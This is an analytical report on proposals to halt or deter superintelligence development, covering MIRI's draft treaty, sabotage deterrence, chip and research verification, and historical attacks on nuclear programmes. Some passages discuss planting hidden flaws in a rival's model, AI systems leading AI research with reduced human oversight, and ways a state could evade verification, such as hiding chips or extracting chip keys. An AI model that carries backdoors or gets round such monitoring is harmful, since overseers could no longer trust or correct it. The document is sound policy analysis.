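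Members could normally buy chips from one another. Sales of chipmaking equipment would need the council's consent, because a country that built its own factories and then left the agreement could keep producing chips for years. The draft presumes that countries outside the agreement will get neither chips nor equipment, which gives them a reason to join. The council could also cap the number of AI chips made each year, so that no member could stockpile them for a sudden attempt to build superintelligence.

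Controls on chips would not be enough if researchers kept finding ways to do more with fewer chips. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of capability has been falling about threefold a year. The draft therefore restricts research on better training methods for general-purpose AI, on training across scattered sites, and on the design and manufacture of faster AI chips. The technical body would sort this work into "controlled" research, which governments would monitor, and "prohibited" research, which nobody could fund, teach or publish. Research on specific applications, such as medical diagnosis or climate models, would remain legal.

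Restricting research is probably the most controversial part of the plan. Scher and colleagues admit that it is "normally a bad idea", and argue only that a halt would fail without it. Their main precedent is the American Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which makes some information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone thinks of it. No higher court has ruled on whether that is compatible with free speech, because the government dropped the leading case in 1979. It would also be hard to decide which research to ban, since a cheaper way to train a medical model might work just as well for a general one. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), which studies how inspectors could check such a ban, deliberately leaves that question open.

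### What would happen to a violator

Enforcement would begin when a government that suspects another of cheating notifies it and the council. The accused government would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. If the explanation did not satisfy the accuser, the council could order a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to a suspected site. The host would have to let inspectors in within 24 hours, and in the meantime officials from other members could watch the site and search vehicles leaving it. No country would have to accept more than twenty such visits a year.

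If the council found a violation, it could demand closer monitoring, make the violator give up chips or call for sanctions. Members could also freeze assets, refuse visas and appeal to the UN Security Council. The draft allows "Protective Actions" only if these measures fail or in an emergency. These include cyber operations against the project, seizure of its chips and military attacks on its hardware. When Scher presented the enforcement options in the talk, one slide showed the escalation ladder from Hendrycks and colleagues' paper.

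The draft allows such an attack only if the attacker has credible evidence of a project aimed at superintelligence, limits harm to civilians, and publicly states its reasons and what would make it stop. The attacker could not use the attack to take territory or change a government. Other members would promise not to retaliate against an attack that met these conditions, and the council would review the attack afterwards. Members would also claim the right to attack projects in countries outside the agreement, which would have made no promise not to retaliate.

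These procedures are weakest against China and the United States, the two countries that matter most. The council needs consensus to order an inspection or declare a violation, and the draft makes no exception for a member accused of cheating, so either country could block an inspection of its own sites. Each would still have its own intelligence services, and the draft lets any member take protective action on credible evidence without asking the council first. In a dispute between the two, the last safeguard is therefore much the same as in MAIM, although the negotiated halt gives them several chances to settle the matter first.

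### What would continue, and what it would cost

People could keep using the AI systems they had before the halt, including those trained with far more than 10²⁴ FLOP. Companies could sell access to these systems and adapt them within the post-training limit. The technical body could also approve larger training runs for self-driving cars, medical technology and safety tests.

Old models could keep running under the halt because they were judged, in August 2025, unable to do much to advance AI research themselves. If they can, stopping training is not enough, and inspectors would also have to monitor what people use AI for. Scher and colleagues accept that this would be more invasive, and cite that as a reason to act early.

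They also concede that a halt would have several drawbacks. The world would lose the benefits of better general-purpose AI, perhaps for decades. AI companies and financial markets would suffer. The United States would give up its technological lead, though perhaps not at once, because American companies could keep running their existing models. But they could no longer use their advantage in chips to build much stronger ones.

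Inspections could leak secrets. Chinese inspectors would have to approve medium-sized American training runs, and the technical body could not withhold information from either government. To limit this risk, the draft provides for supervised access to data, forbids inspectors to take away storage devices and allows less intrusive checks at military sites. These rules would make copying harder, but expert inspectors could still remember what they saw in the code.

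Authoritarian governments could also abuse the system, using its list of AI researchers and its control over large computers for repression. Scher and colleagues answer that the present path is worse, because a controllable superintelligence might leave power in the hands of one to ten people. That comparison is persuasive if superintelligence is close, but if it is decades away, citizens would live under surveillance long before the danger was near. Narrow legal powers and oversight by several countries would help, but the governments most likely to abuse the system are the least likely to accept such restraints at home.

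### Entering and leaving the halt

Scher and colleagues sketch one possible route to the full agreement in six stages, since they do not expect governments to sign it all at once. In the first, the American and Chinese leaders promise not to be the first to use AI-driven cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and both countries start tracking chips. Next they open secure channels between senior officials, exchange confidential reports on their most important AI systems and announce major training runs in advance. The incident channel that the two countries agreed to in September 2026 resembles one item in this stage. In the third stage they negotiate limits and test ways of checking them, and in the fourth the full agreement takes effect. The last two stages are for solving the safety problems and then building superintelligence carefully. The early steps are useful even if the later ones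 never happen, but they do not limit AI development, so a race could continue throughout the first three stages.

The agreement would have no end date. In the paper that accompanies the draft, Scher and colleagues suggest conditions for lifting it. Research on aligning AI with human interests should have a record of success lasting years, and experts should agree that its methods would work on a superintelligence. There should also be strong protection against misuse and a single, globally monitored project to develop AI cautiously. Governments might add conditions about unemployment or the concentration of power. The treaty articles contain none of these conditions. Under the articles, the limits would stay until the United States and China agreed to relax them, so either country could prolong the halt after the experts were satisfied.

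*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* surveys arms control and environmental treaties and finds that none lists conditions under which the whole treaty has achieved its purpose and should end. For AI, it recommends a five-year agreement, during which a new organisation would work out the conditions under which further development would be safe. If members could not agree on those conditions in time, they could extend the halt by two years or let it end.

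A time limit is easy to verify and might make governments more willing to sign. But, as the paper acknowledges, companies that expected the halt to lapse could spend the five years preparing to race. A member that wanted the halt to lapse could also refuse every proposed condition. MIRI's open-ended version avoids both problems, but governments would have to accept a ban without knowing what would lift it.

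The two proposals also differ over withdrawal. MIRI's draft requires twelve months' notice, during which the departing state must destroy its large clusters and chipmaking equipment or hand them over. Other members could still attack its projects after it left, so withdrawal would free it from few of the agreement's restrictions in practice. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* recommends only four months' notice and would let the state keep its chips. The notice period is short because a country outside the agreement might suddenly start to catch up, and because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months. Short notice protects members from outsiders who race ahead, but it gives them less time to respond if the departing state intends to race.

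### Other kinds of halt

Some proposals are stricter than MIRI's. In September 2026 American lawmakers unveiled a bill that would permanently ban superintelligence and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence to police the industry (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). A British bill also seeks a ban (Perrigo, 2026, *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*). National laws would not bind other countries. A few days before the American bill was unveiled, Senator Bernie Sanders called for a treaty with China under which both countries would pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. He compared the proposal to the nuclear agreement between Reagan and Gorbachev (Sanders, 2026).

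*A Narrow Path*, another plan to prevent extinction by AI, instead sets a fixed length for the halt. In its first phase, countries would pass laws and create institutions meant to keep anyone from developing superintelligence for 20 years. The second phase would add international institutions to keep rivalry between states from undoing these controls. Willing countries could therefore begin without waiting for a treaty, though they would have to trust others to follow before the delay did them much harm.

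Proposals also differ in what they would limit. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* centers on a ban on developing AI systems above a set amount of compute. *Keep the Future Human* calls for global limits on both training and running AI. It suggests using chips that need regular permission to keep working, so that an authority could turn a model off by withholding the next licence. This could restrain an existing dangerous model, which MIRI's training limits could not do. It would also give whoever issued the licences enormous power over ordinary uses of AI.

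A more permissive treaty would let development continue until an AI crossed a danger threshold. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* suggests some thresholds, such as the ability to self-copy without help or carry out cyberattacks at a certain level. Many AI companies already have policies of this type. States would keep the benefits of AI for longer, and a promise to stop later is easier to make than a promise to stop now. But they would need tests that a determined developer could not game, and nobody has yet defined the thresholds precisely enough to design such tests.

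Scher and colleagues' main objection is that the warning might come too late. Once a dangerous model exists, a halt has to control everyone who might run it, and governments that see a pause coming have time to build secret data centres. *The Closing Window* (2026) examines how governments could keep the option of a halt open in case they later decide that AI is too dangerous. It considers a regime much like MIRI's, with monitored chips, tracked production and restricted research. Even a government that only wanted to keep the option open would have to start counting chips well before a halt.

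## Could rivals detect a forbidden project in time?

A government that relies on sabotage has to notice when a rival starts an intelligence recursion, while one that relies on a halt has to notice when somebody gathers too many chips, starts a large training run or carries on with banned research. Chips and buildings are easier to see than the behaviour of software, and anyone who wants to train a forbidden model needs them first.

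| Strategy | What states watch | Who watches | When the warning comes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sabotage deterrence | AI systems doing AI research without people | Spies and hackers, later perhaps inspectors | When a recursion has begun or is about to |
| Sabotage deterrence | Very large data centres and chip purchases | Satellites and intelligence agencies | Months or years ahead, but the purpose is unclear |
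| Halt | Production and sale of AI chips | Inspectors at factories | Before anyone can train a model on the chips |
| Halt | Registered chips and training runs | Inspectors, cameras and devices on the chips | Before or during a forbidden run |
| Halt | Researchers and their employers | Auditors, interviewers and whistleblowers | Possibly before a new method reaches a large training run |
| Halt | Secret sites | Intelligence agencies and whistleblowers | Unpredictable, and perhaps too late |

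A government that meant to cheat on a halt would probably avoid registered sites, so the other members would depend on much the same intelligence work as states under MAIM, though they would be looking for chips rather than a recursion.

### Why progress is hard to see from outside

*Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (Arnold, 2025) argues that MAIM requires a clearer view of rival projects than Washington or Beijing is likely to get. Intelligence agencies can count chips and data centres, but progress also comes from better algorithms, new model designs and ways to learn from less data, which satellites cannot photograph. DeepSeek developed R1 for much less than leading American models had cost, and senior officials from the Biden and Trump administrations said it had surprised them.

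DeepSeek published R1 for anyone to download, and a secret government project would presumably be harder to spot. But R1 took about four times as much computation as MIRI's draft agreement allows, so it would have broken a halt however clever its algorithms were. Inspectors enforcing that limit would count operations and would not need to know how capable a model will be.

Arnold worries about both false alarms and missed warnings. American analysts might see China stockpiling advanced chips and conclude that it was racing to superintelligence, when it was really preparing a national cloud computing service. Or they might miss a powerful new model design and fail to act in time.

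One country would also be better informed than the other. At least a dozen American laboratories develop frontier models, which gives Chinese spies a lot to cover, but security at those laboratories is poor. Arnold thinks Chinese laboratories are much harder to infiltrate because they have close ties to a government that faces few limits on surveillance at home. The models that Chinese companies publish partly offset this, though they reveal little about the companies' next models. On this account, MAIM would restrain American projects better than Chinese ones, because China could more easily tell when to act.

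Spying could also make projects harder to monitor. An agent who learns how far a project has advanced may also learn how to copy it, and the state being spied on can't tell which the agent came to do. Both sides would then have reason to tighten security, and a state that feared sabotage might release false information to make its project look less advanced.

Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor visibility raises the odds of conflict, but reply that it does so in any race to superintelligence, with or without MAIM. That is a fair answer to someone who prefers an unrestrained race. It is less persuasive to someone who prefers a halt, because a halt would be easier to monitor at most sites. Rivals would need to find out only how many chips are there and whether they are training a large model.

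### A red line crossed in small steps

Even a spy with full access would have to judge when AI-assisted research had become a recursion. In MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), Abecassis warns of "salami slicing", in which a state advances in steps so small that none seems to justify a response. AI development lends itself to this because a better programming model is usually also a better AI researcher, whether or not the developer intended it. A foreign government would have to judge from a distance what a new model can do, when even its developers cannot reliably predict this and often make the model more capable after the main training run by giving it tools and further training.

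Developers' reports from 2026 suggest that the change is gradual. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June, the company's engineers were shipping eight times as much code per quarter as they had on average from 2021 to 2025, but no system could yet develop its own successor without people. In September, the company's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed tracking the change more directly by measuring how much AI research and development AI itself performs, how well people oversee it and how a developer divides its compute.

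By Anthropic's count, its Claude models were leading 26% of the company's AI research and development (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). "Leading" means that people set a broad goal, supervise and make the final decisions, while Claude does most of the work in between. The 26% was for August, up from below 1% in February, according to the Chinese business outlet Yicai (吕, 2026, *Anthropic公开AI研发自动化数据，透明化压力给到OpenAI等竞品*). AI was at least a collaborator in more than 90% of the work. None of the work that Anthropic measured was fully autonomous, and the company conceded that the line between collaborating and leading is partly subjective.

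OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) described a similar stage, announcing in September that the company had an "automated research intern" able to carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. For now, people choose the research priorities and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system. In November, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that OpenAI's agents could finish 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help, but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks related to running models.

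No developer has reported crossing MAIM's main red line. But if a rival had drawn the line at AI leading a tenth of a company's research, Anthropic would have crossed it some time between February and August. The public learned the figure on 17 September because the company chose to publish it. A line at full autonomy would be less arbitrary, but a state that waited for it would have very little time left to act.

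Better access might not be enough for rivals to detect a forbidden project in time. Anthropic gave METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, extensive access so that it could judge how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR reported in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's own researchers were also very uncertain. Before publication, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to keep it from competitors. A foreign agency working from stolen fragments, without the company's cooperation, would probably do worse than METR.

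Some developers have become more open. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's record of how well its models predict text and proposed that all developers use this measure to set shared safety standards. He admitted in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that the figures show competitors where OpenAI stands. Anthropic plans to let evaluators from several outside organisations work inside the company. Such reports would help a worried rival, but they are voluntary, and a company could stop publishing just as its research became most dangerous.

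Hendrycks and Khoja do not think that a red line has to be exact. They point out that laws often use words such as "reasonable", and that people obey them without knowing exactly where the limit is. In their view, states could start with a rough line and use regular talks to explain how they would respond to particular developments. If talks failed, a state could use an early, limited act of sabotage to show its rival that it had gone too far.

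The comparison with law leaves out the judge, who hears evidence from both sides and decides what was reasonable. No court could do that for Washington and Beijing. Talks can clarify what each side would object to, but they can't establish whether the other side is doing it. Sabotage works as a clear warning only if the victim notices it and agrees with the saboteur about what the victim was doing at the time. A company that believed its research was still under human direction might see the sabotage as an unprovoked attack.

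### The threat and the inspections

Hendrycks and colleagues expect the threat of sabotage to persuade states to accept inspections, which would then help states decide whether sabotage was justified. Abecassis objects that this is circular. To make the threat, a state needs a red line it can monitor, but it cannot monitor a recursion without the inspections the threat is supposed to secure.

Abecassis sees one solution, in which a state threatens ordinary data centres, or targets unrelated to AI, until its rival lets inspectors in. Abecassis thinks that this would be unprecedented, that governments would have reason to resist the blackmail, and that nobody should trust the resulting inspections without careful scrutiny.

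Hendrycks and Khoja believe that deterrence can begin with what each state can do alone and develop into international verification. Spies would provide a rough idea of a rival's progress, enough for a rough threat, and the threat would then lead to better information. This works if spying is good enough to make the first threat believable. China's spying is plausibly good enough, given how poor security is at American companies, but it is more doubtful that American spying is.

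A state could also make refusing inspection the red line, announcing that any data centre above a certain size must admit inspectors or be treated as suspect. Everyone can see a refusal, so the state would not have to know what was happening inside. But the owner might only be guarding trade secrets or military work. The state would then be threatening a site that could well be harmless, which is close to the broad threat that Abecassis describes. MAIM therefore remains possible despite the circularity argument, but the argument suggests that early threats would have to be either poorly informed or very broad.

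### How much warning there would be

The value of a red line at recursion depends on how long a recursion would take to produce superintelligence. In a post quoted by Abecassis, Hendrycks wrote that a recursion "would likely take months and be discernible and disruptable through sabotage". Abecassis answers that others find a much faster recursion plausible, and that a red line could not be set any later than this. Arnold cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who in 2014 described a "fast takeoff" lasting minutes, hours or days. Hendrycks and Khoja describe the opposing view as saying that a recursion might take only days to weeks, but they say most projections put it at months to years.

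Nobody has observed a recursion, so all of these are forecasts. Whether MAIM could work as described depends on which is right. Suppose intelligence analysts need two months to become confident that a recursion has begun, and their government needs another month to choose and carry out a response. A recursion that takes a year would leave nine months to disrupt it, but one that takes three weeks would be over before the analysts were sure.

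Even in the slower case, at the tenfold speed that Hendrycks and colleagues use as an illustration, the rival would make two and a half years' worth of ordinary progress in those three months. By then, its AI systems might be much better at defending its computers. Climbing the escalation ladder also takes time, because a state that starts with a mild response has to wait to see whether it worked before trying a harsher one. A recursion lasting weeks might leave time for only one attempt, which would put the state under pressure to begin with its most severe option.

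A larger margin would require an earlier red line. Hendrycks and Khoja say that inspections could make such lines possible if a recursion proved too fast. Abecassis would put the line much earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in data centres, and accepts that this would delay some of the benefits of AI. A halt restricts nearly the same activities. Both sides think that states would be safer watching for something that happens well before a recursion, so they agree more than their exchange suggests.

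A halt gives more warning, but how much more depends on how many chips are hidden. At the speed assumed in the earlier table, 10,000 secret H100s would reach MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in about two days. The complaint and challenge inspection in MIRI's draft would take roughly a week, so inspectors would arrive after the run had finished. The members are protected by the gap between the limit and the compute a dangerous system would need. If superintelligence took 10²⁶ FLOP, the same chips would need almost eight months, and 1,000 chips would need more than six years. If it took only slightly more than 10²⁴ FLOP, inspections would be too slow, and the members would have to find the chips before anyone switched them on.

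### How inspectors would check a halt

The technical task in verifying a halt is to establish where the chips are and what they are being used for. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) estimates how soon governments could have various verification methods ready. It assumes that the violator would be a state willing to spend billions of dollars on cheating, and that the leading powers strongly want an agreement.

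| Method | What it would show | Time until ready |
|---|---|---|
| Register of chips, owners and locations | Who is supposed to have which chips | Under 1 year |
| Visits to count and identify chips | Whether the registered chips are there | Under 1 year |
| Joint watch on a site's entrances and exits | Whether anyone has moved chips | Under 2 years |
| Tamper-evident chips | Whether anyone has interfered with a chip | 1 to 5 years |
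| Chips that report their rough location | Where a chip is, without a visit | 2 to 4 years |

The methods that could be used soonest require people on site. Countries declare their chips, inspectors check a random sample, and cameras show whether anyone removes or adds equipment between visits. Scher and Thiergart think governments could start this soon, if they were willing to admit foreign inspectors.

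Chips that report their own location would need fewer visits. Servers in different places would each send a signal to the chip and time its reply. Since no signal can travel faster than light, the delays limit how far away the chip can be. Each chip would prove its identity with a secret digital key, but if a state extracted the key, another device could answer in the chip's place. Existing chips probably could not stop a major power from extracting it. Each side would also have to be sure that the other had not built a hidden weakness into the system.

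Finding out what chips are doing is harder. Scher and Thiergart especially favour slowing the connections between chips to hamper training. Technicians would divide a data centre into groups of, say, 128 chips, with fast connections inside a group and very slow ones to the outside. Inspectors could check the cables and network equipment without seeing any code. Slower connections might also harm legitimate services that produce images or video, and they would hamper training less if new methods needed less communication.

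Another approach is for the operator to record what its chips have done, and for a data centre that both sides trust to rerun a sample of the work and see whether the results match. This would be strong evidence, but it needs access to code and model weights, which governments may guard as closely as the location of nuclear weapons. Nobody has yet built a data centre that rival powers would trust with them. Outside measurements, such as how much electricity the chips draw, reveal much less, and a well-funded violator could probably disguise its activity. These measurements are more useful if inspectors first see the code and record the readings that permitted work produces.

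In the longer run, engineers could put a small secure processor next to each AI chip and seal both in a case that destroys the chip if anyone opens it. The processor would record or restrict what the chip does, and an international body could update its instructions. Scher and Thiergart thought one version might take one to two years to develop and another year to produce and fit to existing chips.

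These estimates are from November 2024, when most of the methods needed years of research. In June 2026, *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* still listed chip-use monitoring among the methods that need significant development. A halt that began now would therefore have to rely mostly on inspectors, cameras and a register, and switching off any chips whose use remained unclear.

### Watching researchers

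Restrictions on research are harder to verify than limits on training, because ideas leave no physical trace and small experiments need little equipment. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* cites a finding that developers could have used fewer than eight H100s to work out around half of the innovations behind two leading models. Eight H100s is half the size of the smallest cluster that MIRI's draft would register. The paper identifies no method that could find all clusters this small.

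Two things make detection less hopeless. Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so researchers eventually need more chips to test them. There are also few people who can advance frontier research, and the paper suggests tens of thousands as a reasonable estimate of the number worth monitoring. Its guess is that a legal ban would cut the total effort going into this research to between 1% and 10% of its previous level, but this depends heavily on whether researchers expect to be caught.

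The paper lists 28 methods, and most of those ready now are old. Whistleblowers and conventional intelligence work would probably be the best ways to find secret projects. An American programme for reporting financial crime gives informants 10% to 30% of the penalties and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. A halt could offer similar rewards, along with asylum for informants and their families. Interviews with researchers would also be easy to begin, as would signed statements from several employees that their organisation is obeying the rules, though such statements would do little against a competent cheat.

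Inspectors could work full time at known AI companies, as US inspectors have at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. AI systems could screen code for banned experiments. Inspectors could also review the methods used in training runs on registered chips. A secret team might discover a better algorithm on a few chips, but this review could expose the algorithm if the team then tried to use it in a large registered data centre.

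Such reviews cannot reach a large secret data centre, which *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* considers the hardest problem. Hendrycks and colleagues write that satellites can easily detect undeclared data centres. Scher and Thiergart are much more doubtful, because satellite images may not even distinguish data centres from other industrial buildings and are unlikely to show which of the world's tens of thousands of data centres contain AI chips. They think a search might work for sites with more than 50,000 AI chips, but that tracking chips from the factory is more reliable. Their view seems better supported for the purposes of a halt, where a few thousand missing chips could matter. The difficulty of detection is less of a problem for MAIM as long as dangerous projects need the very largest data centres, which nobody can easily conceal.

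Automating AI research would change what inspectors have to look for. Today a secret project needs both experts and chips, and experts can be interviewed, leave a trail or confess. If AI systems could do the research, the project would need only chips. Inspectors could monitor these systems far more closely than they could monitor people, without raising the same privacy objections, but only if they knew which chips the systems were running on.

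Governments may also not use the inspection powers they agree to. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, any member can demand a short-notice "challenge inspection" of any site in another member country, and the host has no right to refuse, but no member has ever demanded one. A halt that depended on such inspections would need governments to be much more willing to accuse each other, particularly if many accusations turned out to be wrong.

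### What a false alarm would cause

Many of them probably would be wrong, even if the checks were good. Imagine 2,000 suspected sites, of which 5%, or 100, are real violations. The checks catch 90% of the violations and wrongly flag 5% of the harmless sites. They would raise 90 correct alarms and miss 10 violations. They would also flag 95 of the 1,900 harmless sites. The share of alarms that are false is

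95 / (95 + 90) ≈ 51%.

Even checks that are right about 95% of the time produce many false alarms when most sites are harmless. They would wrongly flag about 95 of the 1,900 harmless sites, as many as they would correctly flag among the 100 violations. If only 1% of the suspected sites were real violations, about 85% of the alarms would be false. These percentages are invented, since nobody knows how accurate such checks would be, but any search for something rare has this problem.

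Under a halt, an alarm would normally lead to a complaint and then an inspection. The 95 harmless sites would lose some time and perhaps some secrets. If the inspections were as accurate as the first checks, with independent errors, they would confirm 81 of the 90 violations and wrongly flag about five harmless sites. Roughly 94% of the remaining accusations would then be correct, but the inspections would miss nine violations that the first checks had caught.

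Under sabotage deterrence, a state might act on the first alarm. In the worst case, it would do so every time and attack 95 harmless sites, giving each owner a grievance and possibly a wish to retaliate. Hendrycks and colleagues want inspections to avoid this, and a cautious government would spy further before using malware. But further spying is less likely than an inspection to correct the mistake, because it may rely on the same sources that caused the alarm. It also takes time, which a state may feel it doesn't have if it believes a recursion is under way.

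States can also catch more violations when acting on a false alarm does less harm. More sensitive checks might catch 99% of violations but wrongly flag 20% of harmless sites. Across 2,000 sites, they would miss only one violation, but nearly four in every five alarms, 380 in total, would be false. States could tolerate 380 unnecessary inspections, although MIRI's limit of twenty challenge inspections per country each year would be far too low if the sites were in only a few countries. A state that relies on sabotage could not reasonably carry out 380 unnecessary attacks, so it has to wait for stronger evidence and is more likely to miss a real project.

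This advantage disappears if the accused country turns the inspectors away, as China and the United States could do under MIRI's draft. The accuser would then have to decide whether to attack based on the original alarm and the refusal. A refusal should raise its suspicion, but it is hard to say by how much, since a country would also refuse if the site held a secret weapons laboratory instead of a forbidden AI project.

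## Would the threat of sabotage stop a determined state?

A government that finds a rival's forbidden project still has to make the rival abandon it. In MIRI's *Refining MAIM*, Abecassis tests whether a threat of sabotage could do this, using seven conditions for successful deterrence based on *Understanding Deterrence* by Michael Mazarr of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. A state must be unable to reach superintelligence without crossing a red line, and its rivals must be able to monitor that line and communicate it clearly. The rivals must also have a credible ability to respond and a credible will to do so. The losses they threaten must outweigh what the state hopes to gain, and the state's leaders must be responsive to potential losses and gains.

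Abecassis thinks MAIM's main weakness is the lack of a clear line that rivals can monitor. But even a government with a perfect view of its rival's data centres could fail to deter that rival if sabotage did too little damage or nobody believed the government would dare to use it.

### Can sabotage do more than delay a project?

MAIM deters mainly by denial, so it works only if the builder expects to fail. Abecassis thinks the builder would more likely expect a delay. Developers monitor a model's performance closely during training, and if they notice interference they can resume from an earlier copy. An attack on hardware would have to reach machines of several makes, run by several organisations, before the operators cut the power. It would also be hard to hit enough of the hardware with missiles. Wildeford and Delaney add that a state could rebuild a destroyed data centre or move the work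 to another one.

Partial damage causes surprisingly little delay. Suppose that a project would take 24 months with all its chips, that progress is proportional to the number of working chips, and that sabotage keeps a fraction f of them out of action throughout. The project would then take

24 / (1 − f) months.

Losing 11% of the chips would add three months to the project, losing half would add two years, and losing 90% would stretch it to twenty years in total. The 11% figure comes from Stuxnet, which, according to Abecassis, probably affected that share of the centrifuges within its reach. An attacker would also have to keep the chips out of action while the owner replaced them or borrowed others from consumer services.

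Tabletop exercises, in which people play governments and AI companies, also suggest that sabotage would slow a determined state rather than stop it. In the two that Abecassis describes, Superintelligence Rising and AI 2027, the American and Chinese sides commonly sabotaged each other's projects in secret, and both projects continued more slowly. Abecassis had yet to see espionage, cyber warfare or even missile strikes halt AI development. The sample is small, as Abecassis says. The results also partly reflect what the organisers already believed, because somebody has to decide how much damage an imaginary attack does.

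The players do seem willing to attack. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) reports on Intelligence Rising, which is probably the name of the first of these games. In the game, governments that thought they were falling behind sometimes used military action to stop the leader from deploying a transformative AI. The game's developers said this concern had been growing over time.

In a RAND paper, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) uses game theory to reach a related result. In the simplest version, a prisoner's dilemma, the United States and China each choose once between cooperation and sabotage. Both economies would grow fastest if they cooperated, but each country does better by choosing sabotage whatever the other does, so both choose it. The rivalry gets worse when Root adds "wonder weapons", repeated rounds or the option of a pre-emptive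 strike. Shared dangers such as misuse and misaligned AI could make cooperation possible.

Root's result supports Hendrycks and colleagues' prediction that rivals would want to disable each other's projects. It gives less support to their hope that this would lead to restraint, because both sides in the model carry out sabotage, whereas under a successful MAIM regime the threat alone would restrain them.

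An attacker might succeed without destroying anything, by making the owner distrust its own system. Delaney suggests in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* that China could plant hidden flaws in an American model, or merely claim to have done so, and leave the US government afraid to use it for military purposes. In the comments on Wildeford and Delaney's post, a reader who defended MAIM also counted theft as a maiming attack, because stealing a rival's model narrows the gap between the two states. Theft might prevent domination, but it could make a loss of control more likely by giving a second government a dangerous system.

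### What past attacks achieved

No state is known to have attacked another's AI project to keep it from building superintelligence. The nearest evidence comes from attacks on nuclear programmes. In 2012 David Sanger of the *New York Times* reported that, by some estimates inside the Obama administration, the campaign that included Stuxnet had delayed Iran's programme by 18 months to two years. Other experts were more sceptical because Iran's enrichment had recovered. The attackers also lost much of their advantage when security researchers found the malware and published their analysis.

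Israel's attack on Iraq is harder to assess. In June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, an unfinished French-supplied reactor near Baghdad, because Israel feared Iraq would use it to make plutonium for a bomb. Iraq still had no bomb ten years later, when the Gulf War and the inspections that followed ended its weapons programme. Supporters of the raid give it some of the credit. Dick Cheney, the American defence secretary during that war, later thanked Israel's air force commander in 1981 for making America's job easier.

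Several scholars disagree. In a 2005 article, the political scientist Dan Reiter argued that the raid did little to delay an Iraqi bomb, partly because Iraq would have found it hard to make plutonium at Osirak with inspectors and French technicians watching. Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer went further in *Revisiting Osirak* (2011), arguing that Iraq had no real weapons programme before the raid and started a secret one in response. The new programme had to take a slower and more difficult technical route, but by 1991 it had brought Iraq to the threshold of a nuclear weapon.

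The raid closed one of Iraq's routes to a bomb, but scholars disagree about whether it delayed Iraq from getting one, and by how many years. The answer depends on what Iraq would have done with an intact reactor, which nobody can know.

Before the United States bombed three Iranian nuclear complexes in June 2025, American intelligence agencies thought that Iran could build a bomb in three to six months, according to a Reuters report summarised by Middle East Eye (2026). After the bombing, they raised the estimate to about nine months to a year. A much longer American and Israeli campaign began on 28 February 2026. In May, Slattery, Landay and Banco of Reuters reported that two months of it had not changed the estimate, though most of the new attacks had been on conventional military targets. The White House insisted that the 2025 strikes had "obliterated" Iran's nuclear facilities, according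 to JNS's *Iran still 9-12 months from acquiring nuclear weapon* (2026).

The 2025 strikes added about six months to the time Iran would need to build a bomb if it set out to do so. The estimate of that time was the same in May 2026 as it had been the previous summer, which suggests that Iran had come no closer. Surveillance and the fear of another strike may have held Iran back, which would support MAIM. Or Iran's leaders may not have decided to build a bomb.

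The strikes left Iran with most of what it would need to build a bomb. The International Atomic Energy Agency had estimated that Iran's site at Isfahan held about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, enough for nine or ten bombs after further enrichment, according to Ynet's *Five months into US-Israeli strike campaign, Iran's nuclear program remains a threat* (2026). Most of Iran's 60% uranium is in cylinders roughly the size of scuba tanks. Experts think the stock survived, but inspectors had been unable to return to the bombed sites to check since June 2025, and the agency had lost track of the material, according to Reuters' *First IAEA report on Iran’s nuclear programme since February shows little change* (2026).

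After the bombing in Iran, inspectors lost access, and for more than a year they knew less than before. That should worry supporters of MAIM, even though the threat of sabotage might persuade states to admit inspectors, as Hendrycks and Khoja expect.

An AI developer could protect its model weights even more easily than Iran could protect its uranium, by keeping copies in several places. But an AI project also needs large data centres that run for months, and a determined attacker could hit them repeatedly, whereas uranium can be stored in a tunnel. A bigger difference is that the United States, China and Russia have nuclear weapons with which to respond, which Iraq and Iran did not.

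### Is sabotage worse than giving up?

Even a reliable attack might not deter a state. *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage*, by Mazarr and two RAND colleagues, Iskander Rehman and Karl Mueller, makes this argument in a passage that Hendrycks and Khoja quote. It says a state would suffer "essentially the same" loss from halting AI development as from a maiming attack, because it would lose the programme either way. Unlike a country that can save its cities by not launching a nuclear attack, a state would save very little by giving up a superintelligence project, so it might as well try to build it.

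This would be a powerful argument if MAIM required states to give up AI altogether. But a state that renounced an intelligence recursion could keep its data centres and go on selling ordinary AI. Suppose that this business is worth 1, that success with superintelligence is worth 10, and that sabotage would destroy everything. Leaving aside the cost of the project, an attempt with a chance p of escaping sabotage is worth 10p, so it is better than restraint only if p is above 10%. If sabotage spared half of the business, the attempt would be worth

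10p + 0.5 × (1 − p),

and a chance of just over 5% would be enough. If the state had nothing to keep by holding back, any chance would do, and this is the situation that Rehman and colleagues describe.

The calculation also shows a problem with the escalation ladder. A state would be most willing to use the mildest forms of sabotage, but these give its rival the weakest reason to stop because they do the least harm to the rest of the rival's AI industry.

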